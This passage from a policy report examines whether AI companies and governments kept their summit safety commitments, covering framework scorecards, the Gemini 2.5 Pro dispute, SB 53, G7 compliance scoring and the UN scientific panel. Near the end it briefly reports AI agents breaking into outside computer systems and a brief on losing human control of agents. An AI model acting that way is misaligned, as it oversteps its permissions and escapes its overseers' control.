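Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured the frameworks against an ideal taken from industries with decades of practice. Nobody in Seoul promised to meet that ideal, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that the company kept a third of its promise. The scores are better evidence of a framework's quality than of whether the company did what it said it would. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, a connection that Stelling and colleagues disclose.

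Rankings also depend on which evidence is assessed. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, where Meta had made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, and scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. The tracker AI Lab Watch, which also covers safety practices beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A good framework also doesn't prove that a company behaves well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the developer's description of a model and its testing), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The company then removed those thresholds from the final version.

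The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the broadest grades, covering six areas of company conduct. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. The index is the most current evidence of how company conduct is changing, but its grades don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek never signed them, and the index also covers matters they don't, such as military use.

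### How the answer moves with the rule

Twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60%, published frameworks. Ten of the original sixteen did, or 62.5%. The other two companies that published, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. Other rules give very different results for the same companies.

| Rule for keeping the promise | Of the original 16 | Of all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published a framework, counting IBM's and Samsung's documents | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |
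| Published a framework for severe risks | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| The framework also sets capability thresholds | 8 (50%) | 9 (45%) |
| It also has conditions for halting deployment and development | 6 (38%) | 6 (30%) |
| The framework scores at least 50% from SaferAI | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Adding the four later signatories lowers the result by at most eight percentage points, and changing what counts as a framework affects it far more. The fourth rule is probably the fairest reading of the Seoul text, since the companies promised both to set thresholds and not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not contain. The last rule is an unfair test of compliance, for the reason already given, but a journalist who wanted a damning figure could use it without misstating any number.

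The fourth rule also gives the same score as The Midas Project's tracker, since six of the sixteen companies are not on its list of failures. But they can't be the same six, because Meta fails in the tracker and passes in the table above, where an element only has to be present.

The count also depends on the date of the check. xAI's framework was still a draft in March 2025, so a scorer who accepted only finished documents then would have counted nine of the original sixteen companies, or 56%. If Anthropic's February 2026 revision means it no longer has conditions for halting development, the fourth rule now gives five of sixteen, or 31%, assuming no other company has changed its framework.

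### A fuller rubric: the White House commitments

None of these scorers worked through the Seoul text phrase by phrase. Another group did this for an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the White House in three rounds between July 2023 and July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had signed. (Only nine of them were also among the original sixteen in Seoul.)

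The White House text has eight commitments, including ones on testing by outside experts, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and labelling AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment on researching risks to society into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy, and protects children.

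They then searched for evidence on each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, starting with the company's own policies, technical reports and blog posts. They used an AI search tool to find further documents, which they checked by hand. They accepted only what the company itself had disclosed by the end of 2024, so press reports and leaks didn't count. A company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

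The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

With a rubric like this, anyone can look up an indicator and dispute a particular mark, which isn't possible with a letter grade alone. Using the original wording also stops a scorer from adding demands that the companies never accepted. But a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. Some of the eleven zeros also went to companies that mostly do not develop models and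 so have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how secure the models were.

OpenAI's 83% here is also compatible with its 33% from SaferAI, because the scores cover different promises and a company gets a full point on a yes-or-no rubric for something that SaferAI might mark at 25% or 50%. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them. The Seoul text does this for the framework itself, with a named document and a date, but not for most of what the companies promised to do afterwards.

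### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation of a breach concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, the company released an "experimental" version of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, free to everyone, without publishing anything about safety testing. It released a model card on 16 April. According to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, the first version of the card did not mention external testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

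Fortune (2025) asked Google in early April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and got no answer. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter published by PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and complained that the model card had little on external evaluations.

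Google rejected the charge. In April a spokesperson had told Fortune that any suggestion the company had reneged was "inaccurate". In an August statement quoted by TIME, Google said, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." The company added that the UK's institute and other outside testers had checked Google's models, including Gemini 2.5.

Google has the stronger case on the timing of the model card, at least going by the wording of the commitment. The companies promised in Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but not to publish the results by then, and Google says it tested the model before release. Even PauseAI claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of this commitment.

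The complaint about outside testers is stronger. The companies had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and others took part in assessing their models, and for five months Google would not say whether the British institute had been involved. Its August statement gave at least part of the explanation. But the commitment has no deadline and doesn't require an explanation for each model, so Google could reply that it had complied late, or even that its general descriptions were enough.

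The lawmakers seem to have recognised these gaps. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its testers. All three changes would have made the original promise easier to check. Other companies have also relied on ambiguities in their pledges. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". If that is right, the Seoul commitments didn't apply to the model.

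### State laws and the question of credit

In September 2025 California made much of the Seoul promise law through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's provisions in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators.

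| What companies promised in Seoul | What SB 53 requires |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | No equivalent; describe how the company reviews risks when deciding to deploy |
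| Explain how outsiders are involved | For each new model, report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Explain changes of approach publicly | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| No penalty | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The law is stricter than the Seoul commitments on disclosure but weaker on conduct. It would settle much of the Gemini dispute, because a company must now publish its report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others, though it wouldn't have to name its testers. The law also sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company could set lax thresholds and still comply.

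SB 53 probably does little to increase the number of published frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which had already published frameworks. The law mainly makes it harder for these companies to abandon or ignore them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to California's.

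Statements by the laws' sponsors support giving Seoul some credit. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, told the privacy association IAPP that the bill largely replicated promises companies had made to the Biden administration and in Seoul. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised", he said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In California, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", though it doesn't mention Seoul. Sponsors have a political reason to talk this way, since it is hard for a company to call a duty unworkable after promising to perform it. But Seoul could have made the laws easier to pass for the same reason. By 2025 legislators could point to a dozen existing frameworks, and Anthropic, which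 had one, supported SB 53.

However, California's effort began before the Seoul summit. In February 2024, three months before the summit, Wiener introduced SB 1047, an earlier and much tougher bill that would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Safety frameworks appeared even earlier. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the White House commitments date from that July. New York's sponsors also had another model in the EU's rules, which they cited in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. Under those rules, developers of the most powerful models can show compliance by following a code that calls for safety frameworks.

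The second case is more convincing for the laws. Without Seoul, California would very probably still have passed a law requiring safety frameworks, and New York would probably have had much the same reasons to follow. Seoul may have helped slightly by making publication normal among companies that would otherwise have fought it.

Seoul's influence on the companies is easier to see. METR's comparisons covered three policies in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025, after the deadline had passed, and the count stayed at twelve for the rest of the year. Companies responding only to public pressure or their own worries about risk would have had no particular reason to stop there. Some of the nine companies added would presumably have written frameworks later to satisfy the EU or California, so Seoul may have brought their publication forward by a year or so. Naver and Cohere are smaller and may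 fall outside the California law, so without the summit they might not have published at all.

There are also signs, though weaker ones, that the Seoul commitments influenced companies in China. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the wording on testing for severe threats and being open about what models can do closely resembled Seoul's. But Chinese developers have disclosed little so far. In a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, only three of thirteen had published the results of any risk evaluation.

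## Whether governments kept their summit promises

Fewer people track governments' summit promises than companies' promises. Anyone can check a company's website for the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Governments mostly agreed to cooperate, support or explore, and the evidence that they did so is scattered through budgets, laws and speeches in many languages. The AI summits have no secretariat to collect it.

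The work is also slow. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has tracked summit promises every year since 1996. Its latest annual report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), takes 671 pages to assess what the G7's eight members (seven countries and the EU) did about 20 promises, a total of 160 judgements. Assessing 20 promises for each of the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration would take 1,780 judgements, or about 7,500 pages at the same length per judgement.

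The group doesn't cover the AI summit series, but it has scored some of the promises about AI that G7 leaders have made since 2018.

### How the G7 Research Group scores a promise

The researchers are academics, students and professionals who work on the reports unpaid. Their rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026).

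Analysts begin by extracting the commitments from the leaders' texts. A commitment has to be collective, about future action, specific enough to measure, and politically binding. Whether it is binding depends largely on the verb. Analysts count statements that leaders "pledge" or "agree" to do something, but not statements that they "welcome" or "urge" something. Verbs such as "support" and "promote" count in some contexts. A sentence with two distinct goals usually counts as two commitments.

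The group then chooses about 20 commitments to score, from a total of 148 in 2025 and 653 in 2023. The selection is supposed to reflect the summit's main themes and documents. Analysts can also favour promises that governments could keep within a year and that have reliable information available.

For each promise, the analysts define the important words and write down what a government must do to earn each of three scores: +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or contrary action. They then search public sources for relevant actions between one summit and the next. For the 2025 promises, they looked at actions from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. If they find no evidence either way, the government gets −1. Action by a state or province can count, so an analyst could credit the United States with California's SB 53 even though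 the federal government had no part in it.

Finally, the group averages the eight members' scores. Because few readers are used to a scale from −1 to +1, it also converts the average to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

For example, leaders at the 2024 G7 summit in Apulia, Italy, promised to try to "ensure" that AI makes employment more inclusive and its opportunities more equal. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required at least four "strong actions" for full marks. Funding research on how AI will change work and adding AI to school curriculums were strong actions, while attending a meeting on the subject or consulting trade unions was a weak one. A government with one to three strong actions, or several weak ones, scored 0.

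France got 0 and the other seven members got +1. The average is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875, which the group rounds to +0.88. Adding 1 to 0.875 and halving the result gives 94%.

This figure shows that nearly every member took several relevant actions in eleven months, but not that opportunities at work became more equal. The analysts defined "ensure" as making something certain to happen, yet a government could earn full marks for four programmes even if none of them had any effect.

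### The scores on AI

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) lists the AI commitments from each G7 summit and the scores for four of them. The next table adds the scores from the group's reports on the 2024 and 2025 summits.

| Summit | AI commitments | Promise scored | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | Promote training and reskilling | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
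| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | Rally partners around an "open and human centric approach" | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | Foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 48 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | (same 48) | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

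Kirton, who directs the group, gives an average of 92% for the four promises up to 2023, compared with 78% for all G7 promises on all subjects. He concludes that what the leaders promise, "their governments then do back home". Including the other three scores lowers the average to 91%. The group also gave a score of 94% to the 2025 AI statement's general promise on closing digital divides.

The 100% score for Hiroshima is hard to check because that promise is not among the 20 in the group's main report for the year, *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024). The evidence for the score must be somewhere else.

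Scores also change with the date of the check. In the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026), which covers actions up to late December 2025, the promise on small firms scored 75%. By June, its score had risen to 88% because France and Germany had moved from partial to full compliance. Over the same months, the score for a promise on peace in the Middle East fell from 94% to 81% because the United States went from +1 to −1.

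### What a high score can hide

Vague promises are easier to keep. In 2025, all eight members earned full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity", which a large government would almost certainly do in any year. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets with a set of minimum criteria, and an analyst can check whether such a roadmap exists. But some precise promises do well. The 2023 promise to set up the Hiroshima AI Process specified a working group and a deadline of the end of that year, and it scored 100%, though it only required officials to hold discussions. Seven AI scores are too few to establish how much vagueness raises the average.

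The percentages also make compliance look better than the judgements behind them do. No member fully kept the promise on the minerals roadmap. Five scored 0 and three scored −1, which converts to 31%. Across the whole 2025 report, members were judged to have fully kept their promises in 106 of 160 cases, or 66%. The published average is 80%, which readers will probably take to mean that governments kept four promises out of five.

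The choice of promises matters even more for AI. The seven in the table come from a list of 105, and none of them is about severe risks. At Apulia, about three weeks after the Seoul summit, the G7 leaders promised to build on Seoul's outcomes and to deepen coordination between their AI institutes. The group scored neither promise. The rules may explain this without any bias, since they favour promises with plenty of public evidence, and governments publicise training schemes more than model testing. Even so, the 92% mostly reflects economic and social policy and diplomatic meetings, and provides very little information about safety.

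The method also gives governments credit for actions rather than outcomes. The manual lists official statements and attendance at meetings among the actions that can count towards compliance, although it ranks them below spending or legislation. For a promise to attend a later summit, a leader earns +1 for attending and 0 for sending a deputy. A government that fulfils a promise by chance can also get credit, because the rules do not require proof that the summit caused the action.

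Compliance scores are even further from measuring impact. The manual suggests estimating a summit's potential impact by multiplying each member's compliance by the size of its economy. In a trial on the G20's emergency summit of March 2020, the United States complied at 59% and Australia at 91%, but the estimated impact was about ten times larger for the United States. Because the formula weights compliance only by economic size, it would give the same result for a useful promise and a useless one.

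The group has reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Volunteers could not score all 653 promises, and the selection rules at least require a range of subjects. The manual separates compliance from whether it helped, and gives more weight to an action when evidence links it to the summit. The reports include the definitions and scoring rules, and the group invites corrections and will change a score if new evidence comes in. The method can also detect failures to keep promises, and in 2025 members' averages ranged from 65% for Japan to 95% for the EU.

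Another reply is that leaders pay attention to the scores. When Angela Merkel hosted the G7 in 2015, she cited the University of Toronto's finding of about 80% compliance, and 87% for Germany, and said the members would check their progress again the next year. This is some evidence that scoring keeps old promises on the agenda, though Merkel also had an obvious reason to mention the scores because Germany had done well.

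The manual's argument about motives is weaker. It treats the long hours governments spend negotiating a text as confirmation that they are willing to carry it out, but governments also use those hours to remove commitments they don't want to make.

### Self-reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process

Another way to track promises is to ask the governments that made them. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, describes what governments have done about the roadmap that G7 leaders launched in June 2025. Japan's entry includes its AI Act, which may well serve the roadmap's aims but can't have resulted from it, because Japan enacted the law in May 2025, the month before the leaders met.

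The G7's most developed reporting system covers organisations that develop advanced AI, not governments. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced a code of conduct for these organisations. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, to find a way to monitor how they apply the code, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that helped design the reporting form, and all four later filed reports.

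The OECD launched the system in February 2025. Its form had 39 questions in seven sections, by Brookings' count, on topics such as how an organisation tests for risks and reports incidents. The first 19 responses appeared that April, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The first round eventually produced 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

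Under the original rules, the secretariat checked that each organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links. The OECD stated that it would "not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, so this conclusion summarised what the organisations had written about themselves. The reports make it easier to compare companies and let critics hold a company to account for publishing a false answer, but a complete set of answers isn't evidence that a company follows the code.

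On 28 May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting form, simplified mainly for small and medium-sized companies. The new form has separate questions for organisations that build models, those that build applications on them, and those that only use them. It also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and the next review would include those that reported by 1 September.

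That would be at least twice as many as in the first round, but the new participants vary widely. The list of pledges includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round but are not on the list, though they could still report later. For severe risks, a report from a leading developer is more useful than dozens from companies that use other people's models. The number of reports is therefore a better measure of how widely the practice has spread than of how well anyone is managing those risks.

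The G7 digital ministers praised the revised framework as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" in a declaration published the day after the launch (G7, 2026). The leaders' Évian texts then left out the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues noted, so the Toronto researchers will have no Évian promise about it to score.

### What became of the Seoul risk thresholds

The most specific promise governments have made at the AI summits came in Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to have proposals on thresholds for severe AI risk ready by the Paris summit.

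France, as a signatory and the next host, was well placed to follow this up. But it "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the earlier summits, according to *AI Action Summit*, a post by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. The Paris statement contains no threshold and no account of progress towards one. At least six of the 27 countries, including the United States and Britain, did not sign it.

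India had also signed in Seoul, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention thresholds either. No government seems to have announced that it was abandoning the plan, but the plan no longer appears in the texts. Promises can easily lapse this way when nobody is responsible for asking about them at the next summit.

Some of the work may have continued out of public view, for example in the safety institutes. The closest plan in a later joint text came in May 2026, when the G7 digital ministers declared that they would start discussions with the OECD, the international network of safety institutes and others to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". This could make it easier to see where companies' thresholds differ, but it would not commit governments to agreeing on a threshold. Most of the thresholds in use today are ones that companies wrote for themselves.

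The Toronto method could give this promise very different scores, depending on what analysts counted as compliance. If they required joint proposals by the Paris summit, they would probably give every government −1, or 0%. If they accepted meetings and early research as work in progress, they would give 50%. Under a rule like the one for the Apulia promise, which gave full marks for any four strong actions, a country with an active safety institute could score 100%. Requiring joint proposals fits the purpose of the promise best, because the ministers set a date for a joint product, even though they called it only an "ambition".

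The promise could still return, because two of the 27 countries that made it will host upcoming summits, Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028. Both are listed in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields.

### A tracker for the whole series

After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI promised to track "past and future commitments" from all the summits. Its paper *Building Momentum* said that people should be able to say what governments had agreed at each of the four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". The Partnership planned to discuss progress at two UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026, the AI for Good summit and the Global Dialogue, and to hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit.

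The pledge sets no date for first results and doesn't specify which promises the organisation will track or how it will decide whether someone has kept them. Those choices will largely determine the tracker's results. Under the Toronto rules, for example, most of the products in the New Delhi Declaration would probably not count as commitments, because the signatories only "take note of" them. The tracker would then have very little to check from the summit with the most signatories. Counting every charter and platform would give it much more to check, but often it could only check whether a website exists.

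## The institutions and reports the summits left behind

By the New Delhi summit, governments had dropped most of what they wrote about severe risks at Bletchley and Seoul. The safety institutes and the scientific report that began at those two meetings continue, and GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* lists both among the meetings' main results. The summits' most durable products may therefore be institutions and reports rather than declarations, though a new institution is only an output until someone acts differently because of it.

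The next table covers the main candidates, including three that came from the UN and from China's own meetings.

| Body or report | Task | Who pays | End of mandate | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National safety institutes and their network | Test advanced models and share methods | Each member's government | None set | National decisions; network planned in Seoul |
| International AI Safety Report | Review research on AI capabilities and risks | Britain provides the secretariat | None set | Bletchley |
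| UN scientific panel | Yearly report on opportunities, risks and impacts | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Members' terms end in February 2029 | UN General Assembly |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yearly meeting of all UN members | Unclear | After the May 2027 session | UN General Assembly |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Align rules and help members build AI | Unclear | Intended to be permanent | China |

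### The safety institutes

The British institute has the longest record. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how it grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million, far more than its American or EU equivalents received. Its stated aim was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. The institute relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, since no British law requires them to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that once his company provided a model, the institute's staff were "instantly running large-scale tests". His account is good evidence that the testing happens, but it doesn't show that any company changed or delayed a model because of it.

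The United States launched its own institute alongside the British one. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. This testing is in line with the Bletchley testing plan and has continued under a new administration that rejects global AI governance.

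But CAISI may not keep the leading role. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. It doesn't mention testing, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would use CAISI's evaluations or run in parallel.

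The institutes have also changed their names and purposes. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech. The US Commerce Department adopted the name CAISI that June and gave the centre the extra job of guarding against foreign regulation of American technology. The international network, which ten members launched in November 2024, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later, so none of the three now has "safety" in its name. The changes matter more to people worried about discrimination than to those worried about catastrophe, because the work on cyberattacks and biological weapons continues.

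The network has no power over its members or over developers. No treaty protects the institutes, so any government can close its own. On 23 July 2026, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) held a forum on the summer's AI meetings, where participants generally agreed that governments also need independent evaluators outside the institutes.

### The International AI Safety Report

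The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research and does not test models. The UK government (2024) published the first version on 17 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, with a contact address for the secretariat at Britain's technology ministry. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Another edition is not guaranteed, since the report depends on Britain continuing to host the secretariat and on researchers continuing to give their time.

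Governments can also advise on the work through a panel whose members are listed by country. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists both academics and serving officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI.

Some evidence suggests that legislators have used the report. It groups risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, and participants at the Brookings-CEPS forum noted that these categories appear in Chinese AI law and are shaping efforts to track those risks. They also discussed how the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on both the report and the state's own expert study. If both claims are right, a document commissioned at a summit has influenced law in the two countries with the most advanced AI.

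The Chinese case needs more support than an anonymous remark, since the forum's rules keep speakers' names out of the published summary. The three categories are also broad enough that they could have come from elsewhere. Comparing the dates and wording of successive Chinese drafts would be a better test.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

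The members serve until 11 February 2029, which is why analysts describe the panel as having a three-year mandate. The United Nations' *FAQ* calls the panel itself a standing body, so the General Assembly could presumably appoint new members when these terms end. The panel covers only non-military AI.

Its finances are less secure. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and other help without which the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". Because the panel depends on these four voluntary donors, it could run into trouble well before its mandate expires.

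The members met for the first time in March 2026, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published the preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. The panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

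The report contains no policy recommendations. The General Assembly had asked for work that was "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs defended this approach at the launch. A reporter asked why they had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, given that the US government had just restored access to Anthropic's strongest models. Bengio replied that if the panel made recommendations, "our work would become very politicized". According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

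This is a reasonable choice for a panel whose appointment the United States opposed, but it makes the panel's influence hard to measure. Nobody can calculate how many of its recommendations governments have followed, so observers have to look for less direct signs, such as a regulator citing the report or a legislature borrowing a definition from it.

Attention to AI has grown. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel published its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing human control over AI agents, two days before the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI. But France had called that meeting, and AI agents had been breaking into outside computer systems for months, which would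 have drawn governments' attention even without the panel.

### The challenge to the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel had asked for trust without showing why it deserved it. The preliminary report names the donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. The paper stressed that none of this is evidence that companies or states have captured the panel.

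They also object to the report's method. The panel's mandate is to record disagreement as well as consensus, but the report mostly presents a broad consensus. The panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from those developers and groups close to them. The report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining how the panel set those priorities. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's best-known members.

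They made five proposals:

- publish the method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions
- publish records of the panel's deliberations
- present competing views where members disagree
- publish members' interests and donors' terms, and set up a conflict-of-interest committee
- pool the funding and separate the panel's scientific work from the UN office that runs its secretariat

Several governments had raised similar concerns. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a leading bank. Governments had already disagreed about the panel's independence while negotiating its creation. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding it, and richer countries firmly opposed this, according to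 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

The UN doesn't appear to have responded to the five proposals point by point, but its existing rules address some of the criticism. According to the UN's FAQ, which predates the challenge, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings don't need UN approval. The staff who helped draft the report answered to the panel on matters of content.

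These rules largely address the worry that governments might edit the findings, and they formally give the panel more freedom than its climate counterpart, whose summaries governments approve line by line. They don't address the complaint about money, because disclosures of interest go to the UN and not to the public, and the donors' terms remain unpublished.

Ressa had in effect conceded Tucker and colleagues' point about consensus before they made it. She told reporters that the members "build toward the center" and that the report is "the minimum we all agree on". She considered this a strength, because even the minimum was alarming. The members' agreement is a good reason to believe the report's claims, but readers can learn little from the report about what the members dispute.

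The issue came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A conflict of interest strengthens the case for publishing the declarations, even though it doesn't make a finding wrong, and publishing them would take the panel very little effort.

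### Mixed verdicts on Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had set a standard for judging the session, warning that it could not be "reduced to two days of scripted national statements". It recommended regional consultations, open written submissions and hybrid formats.

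The organisers held six months of consultations, took written submissions and included companies, academics and civil society alongside governments. The United States had voted against the panel five months earlier, but it sent a White House adviser, who spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth.

Participants at the Brookings-CEPS forum gave the session a mixed but broadly constructive review. Several thought the scientific report had moved the UN's discussion beyond helping poorer countries build AI and into safety and security. More than one described Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and couldn't see what would come next, given geopolitical tensions and the coming change of leadership at the UN.

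The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in May 2027. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel will have to present its 2028 report somewhere else.

The forum's summary doesn't record how many people held each view, and the speakers were policy specialists rather than a cross-section of those affected. Those who praised Geneva judged it by who took part and which subjects came up, while the doubters looked for decisions, though a meeting with no power to regulate was unlikely to produce many.

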